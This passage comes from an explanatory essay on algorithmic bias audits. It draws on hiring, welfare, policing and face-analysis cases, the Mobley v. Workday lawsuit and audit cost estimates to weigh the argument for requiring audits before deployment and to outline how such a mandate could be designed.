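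The audit can't identify who or what caused the gaps. TalentClue lets users filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether staff did so, and the vendor told neither the agency nor the auditors how it ranks candidates. The data also lack qualifications and experience, so differences in these may explain some of the gaps. The same person can appear in many records, which makes the results look more statistically certain than they are.

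Even with these limits, the audit gave Barcelona Activa specific things to fix. It could start recording search terms and filters immediately, without the vendor's help. But the records end in 2022 and the study appeared in 2026, too late to help the candidates it describes. A single earlier audit would also have been a poor guide to later years, because the overall gap in shortlisting between men and women shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022.

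### Job adverts and face analysis

Job adverts can reach some groups less than others even if the employer treats everyone alike, because the platform's software decides who sees them. Galdón-Clavell cites earlier research in which women saw fewer adverts for science and technology careers although the advertiser had not targeted men, and in which the platform's own optimisation produced such gaps. People who are never shown an advert are unlikely to notice this kind of discrimination or complain about it.

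Global Witness needed no inside access for the Facebook investigation described earlier, because it could place job adverts as an ordinary customer and look at who received them. The Dutch and French rulings against Facebook followed in 2025, after its software had already selected which job adverts a great many people would see. The rulings are not binding, so they put pressure on the company without forcing it to change the software.

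An older case suggests that publicity can be enough to make companies reduce bias in their software. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. It misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In a 2019 follow-up, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji found that all three companies had sharply reduced their errors for darker-skinned women. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified more than 20% of darker-skinned women.

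The audit probably played a part in the improvement, given the contrast with the two companies that nobody had named. But the named companies might have improved anyway, and they may have tuned their software to this particular test. The repair also required little sacrifice from them, because fewer errors made the product better for every customer. British police faced a harder choice, since reducing the bias meant giving up leads.

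### Before or after deployment

| System | Who found the defect | When | Access | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model | University researchers | After hundreds of hospitals had adopted it | Scores and patient records | Epic released a better version, but many hospitals kept the old one |
| Police database search | Home Office, then NPL | During use | The software, run on test images | Police raised the threshold for a month, and the Home Office bought a replacement |
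| Rotterdam's welfare model | The city, then reporters | During use, then after suspension | Complete for the city; code, model and some data for reporters | The city suspended the model in 2021 |
| Barcelona's employment service | An outside auditor | After years of use | The agency's records, but not the vendor's ranking method | No reported correction |
| Facebook job adverts | Campaigners | During use | An ordinary advertiser's account | Two equality bodies ruled against Facebook |
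| Face analysis | University researchers | While on sale | Black-box | The named companies reduced their errors |

In every row, somebody found the defect only after the system was in use or on sale. But CNAF never tested its model for bias, Rotterdam left its script unused, and hospitals commonly skipped local tests. These cases are therefore better evidence of what happens when nobody tests properly beforehand than of how well such tests work, and they don't show that scrutiny works better after deployment.

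Earlier tests could have found the defects in these four cases. A hospital could have run the sepsis model on its old patient records, as the Michigan researchers did. NPL's test of the police software used stored images, so the Home Office could have commissioned it before the software went live. Rotterdam could have counted the young people in its training data, and the face-analysis companies could have collected a more varied set of photographs. In all four cases the fault lay in the model or its data, and the test would have cost little given the number of people affected.

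Other faults arise from how people and software interact. A laboratory test of the police algorithm would not have shown that some investigators treated a match as evidence. The gaps in Barcelona may have come from staff, employers or the platform, and they changed from year to year. Facebook could have run trial adverts before launch, but who sees an advert depends partly on how users respond, so the result could change later. Amsterdam's Smart Check passed its main bias test on old applications and then failed on new ones. Tests before deployment can miss these faults, so a live trial or later monitoring is also needed.

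The cases therefore support testing before use as a first filter, especially for accuracy and differences in error rates. They give less support to the idea that finding a defect early is enough. Idemia's algorithm passed its test before deployment, but only at certain settings, and the Home Office says police can consider changing those settings later as a matter of operational policy. In 2024, police chiefs reversed a safer setting within a month.

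## The argument for making audits mandatory, premise by premise

Current law mostly does not provide for an examination before deployment by someone who can report that the system fails. Supporters of mandatory audits want to require one, and their argument has five premises.

1. Some decisions made with AI do serious harm that is hard to undo.
2. Testers can detect much of that harm before anyone uses the system.
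3. Companies and public agencies will not look hard enough unless the law requires it.
4. Remedies after the fact come too late, or never come.
5. The harm that audits prevent outweighs their cost.

Conclusion: the law should require an audit before deployment.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If lawsuits compensated victims quickly and fully, for example, the fourth premise would fail and audits might not be worth the money. EPIC makes nearly the whole argument when it criticises Colorado for dropping "important safety and testing requirements". The European Commission agrees that existing law is insufficient, but settled for self-assessment in most high-risk uses. That makes the third premise ambiguous. It could mean that companies won't test, or that they won't test honestly and share the results, and only the second reading justifies an outside auditor.

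### Harm that is serious and hard to undo

Hardly anyone denies the first premise for cases like the Dutch childcare scandal, but people disagree about how many systems can do that kind of damage. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the EU's approach, placed about 35% of sectors by value in the high-risk category. CEPS, a research institute that had studied the proposal's costs for the Commission, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the law covers particular uses within a sector. In education, for instance, the proposal covered software that assesses students or decides who gets a place, but not a timetable planner. CEPS assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk.

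The premise is weaker where a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere, but applying elsewhere offers less protection when many employers use the same software. If ten recruiters each have a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified person, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject that person is about 0.1%. If all ten follow the same score, it is 50%. Real tools fall somewhere in between, because employers set them up differently and a score often depends on the job. The premise is strongest for benefits offices and courts, where the person has no alternative.

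### Harm that depends on how people use the tool

Some harm arises only when people use a tool in a certain way, and a test of the software alone will miss it. Workday, a large maker of recruitment software, makes a version of this argument to defend itself against a discrimination lawsuit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says that each customer turns on and configures the screening features, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. On this view, a court could judge the tools' role only job by job.

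The harm a rating tool does depends partly on how an employer uses it. Suppose a tool rates 100 younger and 100 older applicants. It rates 20 of the younger applicants "strong" and 20 "low", and 10 of the older ones "strong" and 30 "low". An employer that ignores the ratings does no harm with them. One that drops everyone rated "low" keeps 80 younger and 70 older applicants, an impact ratio of 0.88. One that interviews only the "strong" applicants has an impact ratio of 0.5.

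The harm varies with the employer, but a tester can calculate all of these ratios before the tool goes on sale, and the provider can warn customers against the worst setting. Federal judge Rita Lin reasoned similarly in the Workday case. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) treats whether the system disadvantages people over forty as one common question, however much weight each employer gives the system's recommendations.

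Testing before use cannot show whether recruiters will read a "fair" rating as a rejection, so the second premise holds mainly for faults in the model and its data. That premise supports an early audit but gives no reason to stop auditing once the system is in use.

### Whether companies would test anyway

Vendors have their own reasons to test. Employers can be liable for a vendor's tool, so their lawyers tell them to question vendors about bias, and a vendor with no answer may lose the sale. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes a statement in which Workday said it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups.

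When Colorado replaced its AI law, legislators removed the duty to assess and kept liability. A bipartisan committee recommended the changes after concern grew about overregulation, according to *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, by the law firm Goodwin. The firm expects that companies may adopt much of the testing the state no longer requires, to protect themselves against discrimination claims. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), published by the Washington Legal Foundation, explains that from October 2027 Connecticut will likewise require no bias audit, but courts may consider whether a company tested for bias. The foundation, a pro-business legal group, published advice that employers test for discriminatory effects even where no law requires it.

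A test can also produce evidence against the company that ran it. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, tells employers that "the problem with looking is that you may also find problems". Bussing recommends looking anyway, with a lawyer's help to fix any problems and protect the information. That is sensible advice for an employer, but a confidential test gives applicants and regulators no information. Some New York employers similarly paid for an audit and then kept it private.

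Public agencies feel less of this pressure because people on benefits cannot switch to another provider. Rotterdam did not use its bias script, and France's family benefits agency never audited its model for bias.

California dropped a testing requirement from its draft privacy rules. Under the draft, some businesses could refuse people an opt-out from automated decisions only if they had evaluated the tool for discrimination. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the tool now only has to work for its purpose and not discriminate unlawfully. The agency wanted a flexible standard that was easier to follow. The new condition is stricter on paper because it concerns the result, but until somebody checks, a business that never tested its tool can claim to meet it as confidently as one that did.

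So the premise is well supported for public agencies. Large vendors probably do test, but the market fails to produce test results that outsiders can see and trust.

### Lawsuits as the alternative

Discrimination law already lets people sue over a biased tool, and *Mobley v. Workday* is the main test of how well that works. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections by companies that used its software. Some of the rejections came within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Judge Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed the claim of disparate impact. In May 2025 she let the plaintiffs invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have. In June 2026 she also allowed a claim that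 the software uses signs such as employment gaps as a proxy for disability.

Lawsuits compensate victims without burdening tools that do no harm. A court can also force a company to hand over records, which can show what outside researchers could not learn by applying for jobs. The parties in Mobley, for example, now know that 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not.

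But a plaintiff has to show a significant disparity, identify the practice behind it and prove that the practice caused it. Workday's filings of 10 November 2026 show how hard that is. The company argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the great majority of the 15,000. It says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. It adds that applicants describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had switched on a disputed feature.

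These are one side's arguments, and the court has not ruled on them yet. Workday may well be right that its AI never scored many of these people. If so, thousands joined a lawsuit without knowing whether a model had any part in their rejection. Others whom it did score have presumably never thought of joining, because a rejection by software looks like any other. A required audit that included age would have produced the data that the plaintiffs' expert lacked.

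The case is also slow. Lin will hear arguments about group claims on 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley sued, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say employers received more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024, though many of those employers don't use the AI features.

Two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination act does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, HR Dive reports. Lin disagreed in March 2026, but older applicants in the states those courts cover, including Illinois and Florida, may still have no such federal claim. Federal agencies are also less likely to step in than they were. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley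 early in the case, before President Trump ordered agencies away from disparate-impact enforcement.

Audits and lawsuits can strengthen each other, since a published audit gives plaintiffs evidence and the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to fix the faults it found. But the same threat also makes companies reluctant to publish. A law could reduce that reluctance by lowering penalties for companies that test their systems, publish the results and fix the faults, without changing victims' compensation.

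### What audits cost, and for whom

No good estimate exists for the cost of a bias audit alone. The best figures cover wider duties and come from CEPS, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, and *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025), the price list of BSI, a certification company that hopes to become an outside assessor under the EU AI Act.

| Source | What the figure covers | Cost |
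|---|---|---|
| CEPS | A provider's first quality management system, under the EU's 2021 proposal | €193,000 to €330,000, then €71,400 a year |
| BSI | An outside assessment under the AI Act | €6,535 to apply, €2,390 a day for the quality system, €4,356 a day for documents, data and models |
| California Privacy Protection Agency | A package of privacy rules, for a small business | $6,058 to $38,225 at first, then $16,377 a year |

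The Center for Data Innovation used the European figures to claim that the AI Act would cost Europe's economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS, whose study had supplied the figures, publicly objected that the Center had applied a 17% compliance cost to all spending on AI, when only about a tenth of systems would be high-risk. That correction alone lowers the total to about €3 billion, and it would fall further because companies already do some of the required work.

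The think tank had a better point about small firms. Its analyst Ben Mueller defended counting the cost of the quality management system, while Commission staff called that misleading because most AI companies already have one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Start-ups often don't, and a cost of €330,000 is a third of annual revenue for a company with €1 million in sales but 0.3% for one with €100 million. The European AI Forum (2025) complained on behalf of start-ups about duplicate documentation and assessments. The Commission has replied that most small firms build nothing high-risk, and it has proposed simpler paperwork for those that do. Eunews (2025) reported that this should save at least €225 million a year.

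The outside examination costs less than the quality system. If BSI needed five days to examine the quality system and five for the documents, data and models, it would charge a small firm about €36,500 for the first year, after a 15% discount. That is 37 cents per applicant if the tool screens 100,000 people, but €73 if it screens 500. An employer that already pays for a quality system would therefore add relatively little to its costs by having an outsider check it, though BSI's fee would not necessarily cover new bias tests.

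California's figures are harder to use. Its agency expects the rules to cost 52,326 businesses $4.8 billion over ten years, or about $92,000 each. A small business that paid the amounts in the table would spend at least $170,000 over the same period, so many businesses must face only some of the duties. The package also includes cybersecurity audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that narrowing the rules halved the estimate from $9.7 billion. Before that change, CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the draft exceeded the agency's powers and would harm consumers.

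The agency expects benefits of $282 billion, but the only benefit it quantified is less cybercrime. In an earlier summary, it said it could not find the information to reliably estimate benefits to consumers, including less discrimination (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2024).

The fifth premise is therefore the least certain. Critics can cite costs in euros and dollars, while supporters have no comparable figure for wrongful decisions avoided. The benefit also differs by field. If an audit leads a hospital to catch more cases of sepsis, patients gain and nobody loses. If it removes bias from a hiring tool, much of the effect is to give a job to one person instead of another. The outcome is fairer, and employers may hire better people, but these benefits are hard to express as a monetary value.

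### Audit washing

Some critics reject the way the argument is framed because they fear that an audit will lend respectability to a system that nobody should use. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* compares this with greenwashing. A company takes credit for an audit too weak to show anything, and the audit ends up excusing the harm. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned in 2021 that New York's audits could become a fig leaf for vendors. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini's *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) adds that without a common standard for audits, outsiders can hardly verify a company's claim to have had one.

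ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* goes further and argues that today's fairness audits mainly legitimise the systems they examine. Verma and colleagues quote a 1993 accounting study that makes a similar point, in which auditing turns something untrustworthy into a form that "the public can be comfortable with". An audit does harm if it makes the public more comfortable with a system but leaves the system unchanged.

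Others want certain systems or inputs banned. Amnesty International has called for a ban on nationality and ethnicity data in risk scores used to find crime or fraud suspects. Hans de Zwart raised a similar objection to Amsterdam's welfare model because he doubted that a city should be allowed to score its residents at all. A bias audit cannot settle whether such scoring is acceptable, and a good result might discourage people from asking.

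One reply is that a law can ban some uses and require audits for others. The EU AI Act already bans a few, such as most software that infers employees' emotions at work, and no audit makes them legal. A second reply is that critics often need audits to make their own case. The AI Now Institute, which also draws attention to the growing audit business, says outside investigations of sentencing and face-analysis software spurred advocacy. Geiger et al. (2024) looked at several audits, none of which resolved the dispute that prompted it, but still see them as possible successes because each opened a wider debate about how an institution uses algorithms.

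The objection is very strong against an audit that no system can fail, like the one New York requires. It is weaker against one that can end a project, like Amsterdam's live trial, which ended one after a consultancy had approved the model. Sloane takes roughly this middle position in *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap*, calling bias audits a promising idea but current approaches inadequate.

### The comparison with human decisions

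The opposite complaint is that audits hold AI to a standard no human process meets. Jiahao Chen and Loek Berkers made this complaint about Amsterdam's welfare model. The Center for Data Innovation argued more generally in 2023 that regulators should avoid a bias in favour of humans and allow software to do whatever the law allows a person to do. If a city must prove that its model is fair but doesn't have to prove anything about its staff, it may keep the staff even when they are worse than the model.

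The premise of this objection is partly wrong. American discrimination law applies the same test to an interview or a written exam as to an algorithm, and the four-fifths rule is decades older than modern hiring software. The duty to test in advance does differ, for two decent reasons. First, a biased recruiter affects one employer's applicants, while a biased product can affect applicants to thousands of employers. Second, software is much easier to examine. An auditor can give it the same CV a thousand times under different names, but a recruiter would notice the repetition. Sendhil Mullainathan, who helped prove that fairness measures conflict, argued in 2019 that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people for much the same reason.

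But the objection does expose a flaw in many audit proposals, which examine only the tool. An audit should also report the same figures for the current process. If that comparison were the only test, though, a tool could pass by being slightly less biased than a very biased office. A reasonable rule would require a tool to do no worse than the people it replaces, and to either stay within a fixed limit or justify exceeding it.

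### Designing a mandate

Several of these objections apply to badly designed audits, and lawmakers can address them one by one. To answer the suspicion that auditors please their clients, they can require auditors whom the vendor neither chooses nor pays directly. Even the EU's notified bodies don't meet that standard, because a provider can usually choose which one to hire. Raji, Xu and colleagues argue in *Outsider Oversight* that AI policy has neglected lessons from other fields about making outside audits effective.

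In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported on an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories kept choosing their own auditors, while others were randomly assigned one who was paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution. An AI regulator could copy this design, but it would need enough qualified auditors. Costanza-Chock and colleagues catalogued 189 organisations that audit algorithms or do closely related work, and not all of them sell audits.

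A pass mark addresses the charge of audit washing because a system can then fail. Instead of relying on an impact ratio of 0.8 alone, the law could fail a tool only when the gap between groups is both large and statistically significant, and require enough data to detect such a gap. Failure need not mean a permanent ban, since the vendor could repair the tool or show why the job requires the criterion behind the gap. Vendors will also tune their products to whatever measure the law names, so auditors should be free to report others.

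Public registers help people who never learn that a model was used in a decision about them. An entry could list the tool and its version, who uses it, the groups the auditor tested and the results. If every user of a covered tool has to register, the public can also see when an audit is missing. Industry has a reason to resist registration, and plaintiffs have a reason to want it, because it exposes companies to lawsuits.

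An audit for harm that depends on use has to be repeated after deployment, with data from real decisions. A fixed yearly date is simple, but a new model version, a lower threshold or a new group of applicants should also trigger a test, because these changes can matter more than the time since the last one. In 2025 the Commission proposed replacing a uniform plan for monitoring systems after sale with a more flexible framework, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Flexibility saves companies money but makes results harder to compare between products.

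Scaling audit duties to risk answers the complaint about cost, provided that lawmakers choose a good measure of risk. Canada's federal government varies its requirements by a system's expected impact. The EU gives relief to smaller firms, but a company's size is a poor guide to the harm its product can do. A firm with 40 employees may sell a tool that screens a million applicants, while a large manufacturer may use its own model to fill a dozen posts a year. It would make more sense to base the duty on how many people a system affects and how easily they can reverse its mistakes, and to help small firms pay through lower fees or publicly funded test facilities.
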